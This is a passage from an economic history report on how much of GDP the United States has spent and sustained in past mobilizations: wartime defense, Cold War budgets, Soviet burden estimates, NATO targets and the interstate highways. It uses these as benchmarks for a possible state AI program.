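Spending at first fell after the war, even though the bomb had been proven to work. In January 1947 the army handed the program to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. *Atomic Shield*, the next volume of the official history, by Hewlett and Duncan, gives the commission's spending by fiscal year. The shares of GDP below use the same estimation method as the later wartime budget shares.

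| Fiscal year | Total spending ($ million) | Of which plant construction ($ million) | Share of GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 318 | 59 | 0.13 |
| 1948 | 463 | 134 | 0.18 |
| 1949 | 632 | 256 | 0.23 |
| 1950 | 671 | 256 | 0.23 |
| 1951 | 954 | 459 | 0.29 |
| 1952 | 1,766 | 1,082 | 0.49 |

The Commission changed its accounting categories over these years, so the construction figures are only roughly comparable. The totals also include some spending on reactors, basic research and medicine.

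In 1952, the United States spent a slightly larger share of GDP on atomic energy than at the Manhattan Project's peak, and the economy was much larger. Over the six fiscal years it spent $4.8 billion, more than twice the cost of the wartime project. Most of the money again went to plants, with construction making up 61 percent of spending in fiscal 1952. Contractor employment rose from about 50,000 at the end of 1947 to 136,000 at the end of 1952, close to Wellerstein's figure of about 130,000 people for the wartime project.

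The working bomb gave the government a program worth expanding, but the timing suggests that success alone was not enough to produce the largest increases in spending. Spending roughly doubled from a low base between fiscal 1947 and 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power. The largest increases, 42 percent in fiscal 1951 and 85 percent in fiscal 1952, came only after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and the Korean War began in June 1950.

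These figures cover the production of nuclear materials and weapons but leave out the bombers that carried them, which the military paid for. Wellerstein notes that delivery systems made up most of Cold War nuclear spending. This omission helps explain why Carey's footnote gives a much higher estimate for nuclear weapons spending, 4.5 percent of GDP for several years after the war. He appears to have multiplied two numbers from Allen and Chan: nuclear weapons' average share of defense spending from 1947 to 1952, 30 percent, and defense's share of GDP in 1952, 15 percent. The Commission's spending was only about 3 percent of the 1952 defense total, so the 30 percent must include a great deal of military equipment. Even with that equipment counted, 4.5 percent is too high for most of the period, because defense took well under 10 percent of GDP before the Korean War.

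## 1940 to 1953: the threats and politics behind spending above ten percent of GDP

American defense spending rose above 10 percent of GDP twice between 1940 and 1953. The first rise began when Germany overran western Europe in the spring of 1940, and the second when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. Neither attack was on American territory, but each convinced most politicians in Washington that more attacks would follow.

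### The fall of France

In January 1940, President Roosevelt asked Congress for about $2 billion for defense in the next fiscal year. By mid-July he had asked for more money three times. His *Message to Congress on Appropriations for National Defense* (1940) of July 10 lists the amounts.

| Date in 1940 | Request ($ billion) | Situation in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| January | about 2.0 | Little fighting in the west |
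| May 16 | 1.2 | Germany had attacked France and the Low Countries six days earlier |
| May 31 | 1.3 | Allied troops were escaping from Dunkirk |
| July 10 | 4.8 | France had surrendered |

Together the requests came to $9.3 billion, or 9 percent of 1940 GDP. More than half of the July request was permission to sign contracts, so a large part of the spending came later. According to Tax Notes (2022), Congress approved about $14 billion of new defense spending in 1940, including money for later years.

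In his first emergency request, *Ominous Days* (1940), Roosevelt called for an air force of 50,000 planes. The Air Corps had owned 1,200 bombers and fighters the year before. Two weeks later he told Congress that the most obvious lesson of the war was the value of speed, and that waiting for a war before equipping an army was dangerous. Time's *Army & Navy* complained that money was Congress's only cure for unpreparedness.

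In May 1940, most Americans wanted a stronger military but did not want to declare war on Germany. George Gallup's polls from that month, in Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls January 1940-January 1941* (1941), found 90 percent in favor of larger armed forces and only 7 percent in favor of declaring war. In June, 65 percent expected Germany to attack the United States sooner or later if it defeated Britain and France. When Gallup asked about an extra $1 billion for defense, 86 percent approved and 76 percent said they would pay a special tax for it. But $1 billion was only about 1 percent of GDP, so these answers are weak evidence of how people would have felt about paying for a total war.

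Congress was even less divided. The House passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act by 316 votes to 0 after an hour of debate, according to America's Best History, and the act became law in July 1940. Roosevelt's promise not to send Americans to fight in European wars probably made it easier for opponents of intervention to vote for ships and planes.

Defense spending passed 10 percent of GDP while the United States was still officially at peace. It reached 11.9 percent in 1941, and Japan did not attack Pearl Harbor until December 7 of that year. The attack explains the much larger rise that followed. In January 1942, Roosevelt proposed $56 billion for defense in the next fiscal year, eleven times what he had expected in August 1940 to spend in fiscal 1941.

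### Votes on wartime taxes

Congress also extended the income tax from the well-off to most workers, mainly by lowering the income at which people began to pay. Tax Notes describes the main steps.

| Law | Income tax exemption, single person | Income tax exemption, married couple | Top excess profits tax rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1940 acts | $1,000 | $2,500 | none |
| Revenue Acts of 1940 | $800 | $2,000 | about 50 |
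| Revenue Act of 1941 | $750 | $1,500 | 60 |
| Revenue Act of 1942 | $500 | $1,200 | 90 |

The excess profits tax applied to company profits above a prewar average or a normal return on capital. The 1942 act also added a 5 percent "victory tax" on incomes above $624, and employers withheld it from wages.

These laws passed easily. The Senate approved the 1941 bill, then the largest in American history at $3.55 billion, by voice vote after 45 minutes, according to The Pittsburgh Press' *Senate passes huge tax bill* (1941). The House passed the 1942 bill 395 to 2, as Voteview's *77th Congress > House > Vote 140* (1942) records. Federal revenue rose from $14.6 billion in 1942 to $45.2 billion in 1945, according to the Museum of American Finance.

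Although the war was popular, Congress was much more willing to spend than to tax, and agreement on taxes broke down well before the war ended. In 1943 the Treasury asked for $10.5 billion in new taxes, but Congress passed a bill worth $2.3 billion. Members argued that rationing and price controls could hold down inflation without more taxes. Roosevelt vetoed the bill as relief "not for the needy but for the greedy," and Congress overrode him within a week. In early 1941 he had hoped to pay for about two-thirds of war spending with taxes, but in fiscal 1943 the government borrowed most of what it spent.

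### Demobilization and NSC-68

The armed forces shrank from 11.4 million people in 1944 to about 1.5 million in June 1950. President Truman wanted to keep military spending low. According to *NSC-68* (Nitze and Drew 1994), he capped the fiscal 1950 military budget at $15 billion in May 1948. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin the next month, but that October Truman was still calling for cuts to between $5 billion and $7 billion.

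Truman still cut military spending after the first Soviet atomic test. On September 30, 1949, one week after announcing the test, he approved budget reductions that included a military cut from $15 billion to $13 billion, according to *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* (Fordham 1997). Edwin Nourse, his chief economic adviser, told the National Security Council that large deficits during a boom were as great a risk as the military threats. The $13 billion budget was about 5 percent of national product.

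In January 1950, Truman ordered a review of national strategy after learning that the Soviet Union might be able to build a hydrogen bomb. Paul Nitze, head of policy planning at the State Department, led the review. Its secret report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, reached Truman on April 7 and called for a rapid military buildup.

Nitze's group argued that politics limited American military spending far more than production did. It reported that the Soviet Union devoted 13.8 percent of its resources to defense and the United States 6.5 percent. The American figure probably includes spending outside the Pentagon's budget. The group wrote that in an emergency the United States could devote more than 50 percent of its resources to military purposes and foreign aid.

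Much of the evidence came from World War II. Real output fell by about a fifth between 1944 and 1948, and 4.75 million people were unemployed in March 1950, compared with 670,000 in 1944. The group thought annual output could soon grow from $256 billion to $300 billion, and the government could pay for the buildup from that growth without lowering living standards.

NSC-68 contained no cost estimate because Secretary of State Dean Acheson wanted the government to settle the policy before discussing the price. Nitze's own estimate was about $40 billion a year for four or five years, three times the existing defense budget. That would have been 13 percent of a $300 billion economy, and economic growth of $44 billion would have more than covered the $27 billion increase in spending. Leon Keyserling, who had replaced Nourse, agreed that the country could afford it if the government raised taxes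 and controlled scarce materials.

The claim about 50 percent was more doubtful, because the United States had reached only about 43 percent in 1944, after starting with far more idle labor. The estimates of Soviet strength were also too high. Nitze later said the intelligence agencies had counted 175 Soviet divisions as ready for combat, when only a third were at full strength.

### Whether rearmament needed the Korean War

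Truman sent NSC-68 back on April 12 for details of the programs and their cost, and he had still not formally approved it when North Korea attacked on June 25 (Air Force Magazine, 2000). Most historians conclude that its programs would have gone unfunded without the Korean War.

Fordham disagrees, arguing that Truman had decided on some kind of rearmament by the spring, after supporters of higher spending had gained the upper hand in his administration. Nourse had resigned, Acheson had replaced George Kennan with Nitze, and Truman had moved his budget director, an opponent of military spending, to another post. By late May, White House staff had dropped national health insurance and other major domestic proposals from their list of urgent legislation, which Fordham takes as a sign that they were making room for defense.

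Fordham has good evidence that Truman was moving toward higher military spending, but weaker evidence of how large an increase he would have sought. In May, Truman told budget officials that the program was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think." Congress was leaning toward further cuts, and Fordham accepts that nobody can know whether it would have agreed to rearm. Truman might well have obtained a moderate increase without the war, but a tripling of the budget seems unlikely.

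Truman's requests grew quickly after the invasion. In a message of July 19, he said the attack proved that the communist movement would use "armed invasion to conquer independent nations," and asked for about $10 billion more (Truman Library, 1950). On December 1, days after China had entered the war in force, he asked for another $16.8 billion, which brought the fiscal 1951 total to $41.8 billion, according to the Truman Library. Truman insisted that even this was not a war budget. His staff had been preparing the request before the Chinese offensive, so China's entry does not explain all of it, but the offensive did lead the Defense Department to speed up the buildup by two years.

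Defense spending lagged behind the appropriations, rising from about 5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to 13.2 percent in fiscal 1952 and about 14 percent in fiscal 1953. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* estimates that the Korean War itself cost 4.2 percent of GDP in 1952, less than a third of the defense total. The estimate depends on how much spending would have risen without the war, but much of the buildup was clearly for Europe and for nuclear weapons.

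### How states pay for emergencies

Borrowing lets a government spend more in an emergency than taxpayers would accept in a single year. In *On the Determination of the Public Debt* (1979), the economist Robert Barro argued that borrowing also does less economic damage, because the damage from a tax grows faster than its rate. Suppose the damage is proportional to the square of the rate. A tax of 40 percent in a war year and 10 percent in the next does 1,700 units of damage (1,600 plus 100). A tax of 25 percent in both years does 1,250 and raises the same revenue from the same tax base. On this reasoning, a government should borrow for temporary spending and tax for spending it expects to last.

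The two American rises fit Barro's theory fairly well. The government borrowed heavily for World War II, which everyone expected to end. In 1950, Truman warned of "a long period of tension" and quickly asked for higher taxes on companies and individuals, as his July 25 message at the Truman Library shows. *The Charlotte News* reported that Congress's Joint Economic Committee agreed unanimously on the need to raise taxes and pay for the war as it went. The federal budget ran a surplus in fiscal 1951 and only modest deficits in the next two years. These results do not match Nitze's later recollection that the administration relied heavily on deficits.

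Barro's theory may fit World War II more because Congress disliked taxes than because of economic logic, since Roosevelt wanted to borrow less. The theory also takes the spending as given, so it cannot explain why a government decides to rearm.

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over about two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich most heavily around wars fought by mass armies. They attribute this to the argument that when the state drafts ordinary people to fight, it is fair for the rich to pay more tax, because they are less likely to serve and may profit from the war.

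American politics in 1940 followed this pattern. Roosevelt asked for the excess profits tax on July 1, while Congress was considering a draft. But taxes on the rich raised only part of the revenue. By 1945 more than 42 million Americans, about 60 percent of the workforce, paid income tax. Heavy taxes at the top may have mattered most because they made the new taxes on everyone else easier to accept. A national program to build data centers would draft nobody, so its supporters could not make the same argument for taxing the rich.

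In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that people in a crisis demand action, and that officials respond with measures that hide the cost, such as conscription and price controls. He adds that governments give up some of these powers afterward but never all of them. For example, paycheck withholding, which Congress extended to the regular income tax in 1943, outlived the war, so Truman already had an efficient way to tax most workers in 1950. Military spending did not follow this pattern after 1945, since it fell from over 40 percent of GDP to about 5 percent in six years.

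### Threats that did not lead to such spending

Spending on most American wars never came near 10 percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service compares the cost of each war with total defense spending in the war's peak year.

| War | Peak year | Cost of the war (percent of GDP) | All defense spending (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War of 1812 | 1813 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Civil War (Union) | 1865 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
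| World War I | 1919 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| World War II | 1945 | 35.8 | 37.5 |
| Korea | 1952 | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| Vietnam | 1968 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| Iraq and Afghanistan | 2008 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

The wars after September 11, 2001 are the clearest evidence that an attack on American soil is not enough to push defense spending above 10 percent of GDP. The attackers had no large army or arms industry for the United States to match, and spending stayed below 5 percent.

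Presidents have also tried to give other causes the urgency of war. Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis of the 1970s the greatest challenge of Americans' lifetimes apart from preventing war, and described the effort to meet it as the "moral equivalent of war." Federal spending on energy research nevertheless peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP, in 1980. The Congressional Research Service points out that the threat was mainly economic. High prices also gave drivers and companies a reason to use less oil, and when prices fell in the 1980s, the government cut its research budget. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had created to support projects too risky for private industry, closed in 1986. Energy policy included more than research, but even as a whole it was nothing like a mobilization.

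The COVID-19 pandemic is a harder test because federal relief did exceed 10 percent of GDP. The largest law, the CARES Act of March 2020, was worth about $2.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of a year's output, and passed the Senate 96 to 0. Most of the money went to households, businesses and state governments through checks, unemployment benefits, forgivable loans and grants. It replaced income lost when much of the economy shut down. The government spent only a small part of the total on vaccines and medical supplies. The pandemic shows that Congress can approve a sum this large in weeks when the money goes to voters and employers, but it is much weaker evidence that the government could direct a tenth of the economy toward building something.

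The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), uses the pandemic to argue for spending on AI safety. He calculates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risks of AI would be justified in most of the scenarios he models. Jones addresses what governments ought to spend, but the energy crisis and the Soviet bomb test suggest that they often spend little on threats their own leaders describe as grave.

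### Conditions the cases share

The two rises had several things in common that the energy crisis and the pandemic mostly lacked.

| Condition | 1940 to 1945 | 1950 to 1953 | Energy crisis | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile great power or its ally was invading other countries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The government bought most of what the money paid for | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Industry could greatly increase production of the needed goods within about two years | Yes | Yes | No | For some goods |
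| Congress raised taxes on most workers | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In both rises, the government also had detailed plans or requests ready within weeks or months of the attack.

The sample is very small, because only four American wars in more than two centuries took defense spending above 10 percent of GDP, and the two in this period were not independent of each other. Nitze's group used the output of 1944 to argue that the country could afford to rearm, and Truman paid for the buildup with a tax system left over from World War II. The other countries in Harrison's comparison add observations, but they were all fighting in that war too. Since the four conditions in the table appeared together both times, we cannot tell from the American record which of them a government could do without.

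## 1953 to 2026: how long large defense budgets were sustained

The United States once kept defense spending at or above 37 percent of GDP for three years, but it has never kept it above 10 percent for a decade. The table shows the highest share that defense spending never fell below over periods of different lengths, based on annual figures from the Economic Report of the President.

| Consecutive fiscal years | Period | Lowest annual share in the period (percent of GDP) |
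|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1943 to 1945 | 37.0 |
| 5 | 1942 to 1946 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 1952 to 1961 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 1951 to 1970 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 1951 to 1990 | 4.6 |

American governments chose to keep up these shares, and they might have managed higher ones. Even so, the wartime shares are a poor guide to a program meant to last ten years.

### The American burden from Korea to the end of the Cold War

| Fiscal years | Average defense spending (percent of GDP) | Other federal spending, last year (percent of GDP) | Federal debt held by the public, last year (percent of GDP) |
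|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 to 1961, Eisenhower | 10.4 | 9.0 | 45.0 |
| 1962 to 1965, before the Vietnam build-up | 8.5 | 9.8 | 37.9 |
| 1966 to 1972, Vietnam | 8.1 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| 1973 to 1981, after Vietnam | 5.1 | 17.1 | 25.8 |
| 1982 to 1989, Reagan | 5.9 | 15.6 | 40.6 |

Much of the long decline in defense spending as a share of GDP came from economic growth. The Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates FY 1991* (1990) puts Pentagon spending, in 1991 prices, at $227 billion in fiscal 1955 and $223 billion in fiscal 1965, while the defense share fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percent of GDP. The Pentagon also spent almost as much in real terms in 1987 as in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War, but defense took 6.1 percent of GDP instead of 9.4 percent. A government that promises a program a fixed share of GDP is therefore committing to a budget that grows with the economy,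 unlike the Pentagon's in these periods.

The Vietnam War raised defense spending by two percentage points of GDP between 1965 and 1968. The deficit reached 2.9 percent of GDP in 1968, Congress put a 10 percent surcharge on income taxes, and the budget was back in surplus the next year. In the 1970s, civilian programs grew as defense shrank. By 1979, defense had fallen to 4.6 percent of GDP, while other federal spending had risen to 15.5 percent, from 11.1 percent in 1968. Social Security and Medicare had cost only 0.3 percent of GDP in 1950, according to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2007, Historical Tables*.

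Reagan's build-up raised defense spending by 1.1 points of GDP between 1981 and 1986, to 6.2 percent, a much smaller increase than its reputation suggests. Federal receipts fell by 2.1 points over those years and other spending fell by 0.8 points, so the deficit grew by 2.4 points. Lower taxes contributed about twice as much to the extra borrowing as defense did. After the Cold War, defense spending fell to 3.0 percent of GDP by 1999.

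### Eisenhower's limit and its critics

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 expecting the Cold War to last for decades. He wanted a defense budget the country could sustain for that long, and he thought the Korean War level of 14 percent of GDP was too high. He believed that deficits would cause inflation, and that taxes high enough to prevent deficits would discourage the private investment on which military strength ultimately depended. He also feared that permanent economic controls would turn the country into a "garrison state." In an April 1953 speech, he said that one heavy bomber cost as much as modern schools in more than thirty cities. His administration relied more heavily on nuclear weapons, which cost less than a large army, and brought defense spending down to 10 percent of GDP by fiscal 1956.

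Leon Keyserling, Truman's former economic adviser, continued to argue that faster growth could pay for more defense. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the government's Gaither Committee recommended about $44 billion of additional spending over five years, or about 2 percent of GDP a year. More than half was for fallout shelters. The committee thought the economy could easily afford the plan, but Eisenhower adopted little of it.

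The budget figures support the critics who argued that the country could afford to spend more on defense. Defense averaged more than 10 percent of GDP over Eisenhower's eight budgets, yet federal debt fell from 58.6 to 45.0 percent of GDP, which suggests that the government was not near its financial limit. It could sustain this spending because the rest of the budget took only 6 to 9 percent of GDP. The 10 percent share did not last once voters also wanted pensions and medical care, so Eisenhower's caution was more justified politically than economically.

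### Pay and operations, procurement and research

A state AI program would spend most of its money on chips, data centers, power plants and research. It would therefore resemble the part of the defense budget that buys weapons, research and buildings much more than the part that pays soldiers and fuels ships. The Department of Defense's historical tables list these parts separately, but they use gross national product instead of GDP and leave out nuclear weapons work by other agencies.

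| Fiscal year | Pay, including pensions (percent of GNP) | Other operating costs (percent of GNP) | Procurement, research and construction (percent of GNP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| 1960 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 1968 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 1976 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Procurement, research and construction averaged 3.7 percent of GNP from 1955 to 1964 and 2.3 percent from 1982 to 1991. Pay and other operating costs averaged 4.8 percent in the first period and 3.5 percent in the second.

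Governments cut defense investment much faster than payrolls. Between 1968 and 1976, real spending on investment (procurement, research and construction) fell by 52 percent, while real spending on pay fell by 23 percent. Investment then more than doubled by 1987. A program to build data centers would count as investment, the part of the budget that rises fastest when governments are alarmed and shrinks fastest afterward.

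U.S. defense investment fell from 3.4 percent of GDP in 1960 to 0.8 percent in 2023, although the dollar amount rose from $18.3 billion to $219 billion, according to national accounts data republished by DBnomics.

### How the CIA estimated the Soviet burden

The Soviet government published a single, implausibly small figure for defense, so the CIA made its own estimate. Its analysts counted troops, ships, missiles and other items, priced each in both dollars and rubles, and added up the results. The dollar total showed what the same forces would have cost the United States, and analysts used it to compare the size of the two militaries. They used the ruble total, based on Soviet prices, to calculate the share of Soviet output that went to defense.

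Ruble prices were the weak point in the CIA's estimates of Soviet defense spending. Until the mid-1970s the agency put the burden at 6 to 8 percent of Soviet GNP. A Department of Defense (1975) paper described that range as unconvincing and 10 to 20 percent as much more likely. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate, to between 11 and 13 percent. It had overestimated the efficiency of Soviet arms factories, so each weapon had cost more rubles than the agency had assumed. The revision hardly changed the estimated number of weapons, so it implied a heavier burden on the Soviet economy but not a stronger military.

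The revision also raised the CIA's estimate of the share of Soviet defense spending that went to weapons and military construction. In 1974 the agency's director, William Colby, told a congressional subcommittee that their share had fallen from about 40 percent in 1960 to about 20 percent in 1972. After the revision, the agency estimated that it had been about 40 percent since 1970.

The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* discusses why many people doubted estimates that the Soviet Union and the United States spent similar shares of their output on defense. The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one but supported military programs at least as large. Part of the explanation is that dollar estimates price Soviet conscripts at American wages, which makes the Soviet military look more expensive than it was at home. The higher ruble prices explained much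 of the rest. For 1983, the CIA put the dollar cost of Soviet defense at $235 billion, against $204 billion for the United States. American defense took about 6 percent of GNP, so a cost 15 percent higher in an economy half the size comes to about 14 percent.

That is close to the agency's final ruble figures. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001) gives these as 12 percent of GDP for 1966 to 1970 and 16 percent for 1981 to 1985. *Gorbachev's Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a figure of up to 17 percent. According to the publisher of *Soviet Defense Spending*, a history by former CIA analysts Firth and Noren, the estimates were central to Washington's yearly fight over the American defense budget. Both sides had reasons to push them up or down. A range of 12 to 16 percent is still the most reasonable, and if 40 percent of defense spending went to weapons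 and construction, the Soviet Union spent about 5 or 6 percent of its GDP on them.

### Whether defense slowed the Soviet economy

Soviet economic growth fell from 5.2 percent a year in the 1960s to 2.0 percent in the early 1980s, while the defense burden rose. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) found some evidence that defense "modestly contributed" to the slowdown, but they attributed most of it to diminishing returns to capital. Soviet planners kept adding machines, but machines were a poor substitute for workers, so each new one added less output than the last. Easterly and Fischer put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor, at about 0.4 for the Soviet Union, compared with 1.0 or more in advanced market economies.

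That explanation is less certain than it first seemed. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in Easterly and Fischer's statistics that substantially changed the results. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare concluded that the data were too poor to say much about the elasticity. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but reported that a modified model still supported their main conclusion.

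Allen agrees that the extra defense spending itself did little damage. If the Soviet Union had put the whole four-point increase into civilian investment instead, investment would have risen only from 36 to 40 percent of GDP. He thinks moving researchers and engineers into military work did more harm. Even the oil and gas industry, a top civilian priority, suffered. One factory never managed to make a reliable 25-megawatt compressor for gas pipelines, and the most successful large Soviet model was a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry.

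Allen calculates that if the arms race caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it explains more than half of the slowdown. That assumption is far from certain, and Allen himself offers another cause: planners invested heavily in worn-out factories and remote Siberian resources. The steel industry's capital stock grew by 55 percent between 1975 and 1985, but its output grew by only 10 percent. Some evidence on civilian research also weighs against the arms-race explanation. Easterly and Fischer found that such research increased substantially between 1959 and 1984, according to a passage quoted by the economics blog Nintil.

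Defense was probably a secondary cause of the slowdown, since the Soviet economy was still growing by about 5 percent a year when the burden was already 12 percent. Allen's argument about scarce specialists is still relevant to AI, because a program that took 1 percent of GDP but a large part of a country's best engineers could reduce output in other industries by much more than 1 percent of GDP.

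### Israel, Ukraine and Russia

Israel spent a larger share of GDP on defense than either superpower did. Its share was roughly 30 percent in the years just after the 1973 war and about 20 percent or more into the early 1980s. American aid paid for many of the imported weapons. Growth slowed sharply, and inflation passed 400 percent in 1984, before an emergency plan in 1985 cut the government's deficit. High oil prices and civilian spending also contributed to the crisis, so it is only partial evidence that spending 20 percent of GDP on defense is unsustainable. In 2025 Israel spent 7.8 percent of GDP on its military, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026).

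Ukraine is the only country whose military spending is now near World War II levels. SIPRI estimates it at 40 percent of GDP in 2025, and Mappr gives 34.5 percent for 2024. Ukraine's burden has been the highest in the world for four years in a row, according to Censor.NET's *Ukraine’s defense spending rose by 20% to $84 billion*. Ukraine could not sustain this without foreign support. SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending, so the 40 percent leaves out much of what Ukraine's forces receive. Foreign loans also help fund the government, and a SIPRI researcher quoted by Common Dreams expected a large one from the European Union in 2026.

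Russia's burden is much lighter, at an estimated 7.5 percent of GDP in 2025, up from 5.4 percent in 2016. The estimate is uncertain because about 79 percent of the national defense budget is classified. Military spending made up 20 percent of government spending in 2025, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country. Since 2022, Russia has steadily cut the civilian part of its social policy budget while raising the military part. Russia has fought a full-scale war for four years while spending well below 10 percent of GDP, which suggests that governments avoid the higher levels when they can, even in wartime.

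### NATO's target and American plans

NATO members agreed in June 2025 to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense and security by 2035, as The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* reports. The target consists of 3.5 percent of GDP for core military spending and 1.5 percent for broader purposes such as infrastructure and cyber defense.

Only four NATO members, the Baltic states and Poland, reached the core target of 3.5 percent of GDP in 2025, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian research center. It expects the European members and Canada to spend 2.53 percent in 2026, or about $634 billion. Reaching 3.5 percent would cost them roughly another $240 billion a year at the present size of their economies. Under an earlier NATO guideline, at least a fifth of defense spending should go to major equipment and the research behind it. At the core target, that minimum would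 be only 0.7 percent of GDP.

Germany intends to raise military spending to 3.5 percent of GDP by 2029 and has exempted the portion above 1 percent from its constitutional limit on borrowing. Under Barro's theory, governments should fund an increase with no end date through taxes. Borrowing instead makes the increase less certain to survive the next budget crisis.

The United States spent 3.1 percent of GDP on its military in 2025, by SIPRI's count. NATO's figures, reported in The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026), show a fall from 3.71 percent in 2014 to about 3.2 percent in 2026. SIPRI's experts think American spending could rise to $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine ranks seventh in world for military spending* (2026), which would be about 4.5 percent of 2026 GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *President’s FY2027 Budget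 Request in Historical Context* (2026) explains that the budget request behind that figure would cut most nondefense discretionary spending, the annually approved money that funds most civilian agencies.

### Ceilings for a ten-year program

The American record gives several possible ceilings, depending on which part of the defense budget serves as the precedent.

| Precedent (ten-year average) | Share of GDP (percent) | Annual amount at 2026 GDP |
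|---|---|---|
| All defense, 1955 to 1964 | 9.6 | $3.2 trillion |
| Pay and other operating costs, 1955 to 1964 | 4.8 | $1.6 trillion |
| Procurement, research and construction, 1955 to 1964 | 3.7 | $1.2 trillion |
| Procurement, research and construction, 1982 to 1991 | 2.3 | $0.8 trillion |
| Increase in procurement, research and construction, 1982 to 1991, over the 1978 level | 1.0 | $0.3 trillion |

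The first row is too high a benchmark for AI because about half of the money covered pay and operations. Returning to that level would also require another 6.5 percent of GDP each year, which is more than Social Security costs. The second row has little bearing on AI because data centers need few staff relative to their cost, although electricity and researchers' salaries would belong in that row.

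The 3.7 percent of GDP in the third row is the most that the United States has spent on comparable things for a decade without a major war. It paid for every missile, aircraft and ship the Pentagon bought, so an AI program could have all of it only if the military stopped buying weapons. If defense investment continued at its current level of about 0.8 percent of GDP, about 2.9 percent would remain for AI, which is nearly as much as all nondefense discretionary spending (about 3 percent).

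The last row is the best guide for a new program on top of the existing defense budget, because it measures how much investment a rich democracy added and sustained for ten years during a tense but mostly peaceful rivalry. Spending an extra 1 percent of GDP would require raising federal revenue by about 6 percent or cutting nondefense discretionary spending by a third. Borrowing the money instead would increase federal debt by up to 10 percent of GDP over the decade, before interest. A threat as frightening as the early Cold War might raise the ceiling toward 3 percent of GDP, but the government would then have to cut civilian programs that barely existed in the 1950s or raise taxes to protect them.

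## 1956 to 1973: the interstate highways and Apollo

During the Cold War the federal government also ran two large civilian programs, the interstate highways and the Apollo moon landings. Federal spending on each peaked at about 0.4 percent of GDP. Published comparisons put the highways at 2 percent because they count all road spending. Published figures for Apollo range from 0.4 to 0.8 percent.

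### How the 1956 act paid for the highways

Congress had supported an interstate network before 1956 but gave it only $25 million a year for fiscal 1954 and 1955. President Eisenhower wanted a much faster program that would not add to the federal deficit. The Federal Highway Administration's *Part III* (1998) describes how the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 met both aims. Under the act, the network would span 41,000 miles built to national standards, and the federal government would pay 90 percent of the cost. The states built the roads and paid the rest, so a state could get a $10 million stretch of highway for $1 million of its own money.

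The federal share came from a new Highway Trust Fund, which received the federal taxes on fuel and other taxes on drivers. The program was limited to the fund's income, which soon constrained spending. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Funding for Highways, All Units of Government, 1921-1995* (1997), the fund built up about $1.0 billion in 1957 and 1958, then spent $0.9 billion of that over the next two years. Congress raised the fuel tax from three to four cents a gallon in 1959, but spending on the interstates still dipped in 1960.

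Congress divided each year's highway money among the states in proportion to the cost of their remaining work, so that they would all finish at about the same time. The rule probably also helped the program politically, since most members of Congress had construction in their own states for decades.

### Why the estimate grew from $27 billion to $129 billion

The first widely used cost estimate came from a 1955 Bureau of Public Roads report on all the country's highway needs, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Target*. General Lucius Clay, whom Eisenhower had asked for a financing plan, added $4 billion for city routes, bringing the total to $27.2 billion, but warned that the addition would not cover everything the cities needed. Congress then debated a ten-year program at that price, "having lost sight of the limitations of the estimate," as the agency put it.

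The official estimate had already reached $37.6 billion by 1958. It rose to $46.8 billion in 1965, $89.2 billion in 1975 and $133.9 billion in 1981. Congress then narrowed the definition of a finished system, which took about $15 billion off the total. The last estimate, in 1991, was $128.9 billion, including a federal share of $114.3 billion.

The Federal Highway Administration attributes 52 percent of the cost growth after 1965 to higher unit prices, another 10 percent to land, almost 9 percent to changes in road design, and only 3 percent to construction overruns in the narrow sense. The states prepared the estimates, and since they paid only a tenth of the bill, they had little reason to choose cheaper designs.

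Under the trust fund, these increases led to delays. By the end of 1966, ten years into the program, the federal government had paid $20.1 billion, less than half of the $42 billion it then expected to pay. According to the Federal Highway Administration, a 1991 act provided the final construction funding, and the network built under the 1956 act is 42,794 miles long, only slightly longer than originally planned.

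### The highways' annual share of GDP

The Federal Highway Administration (1997) lists federal spending on the interstates for each year. The table divides selected years by GDP.

| Year | Federal spending on interstates ($ billion) | Share of GDP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 1959 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| 1960 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| 1964 | 2.90 | 0.42 |
| 1968 | 3.19 | 0.34 |
| 1971 | 3.55 | 0.31 |
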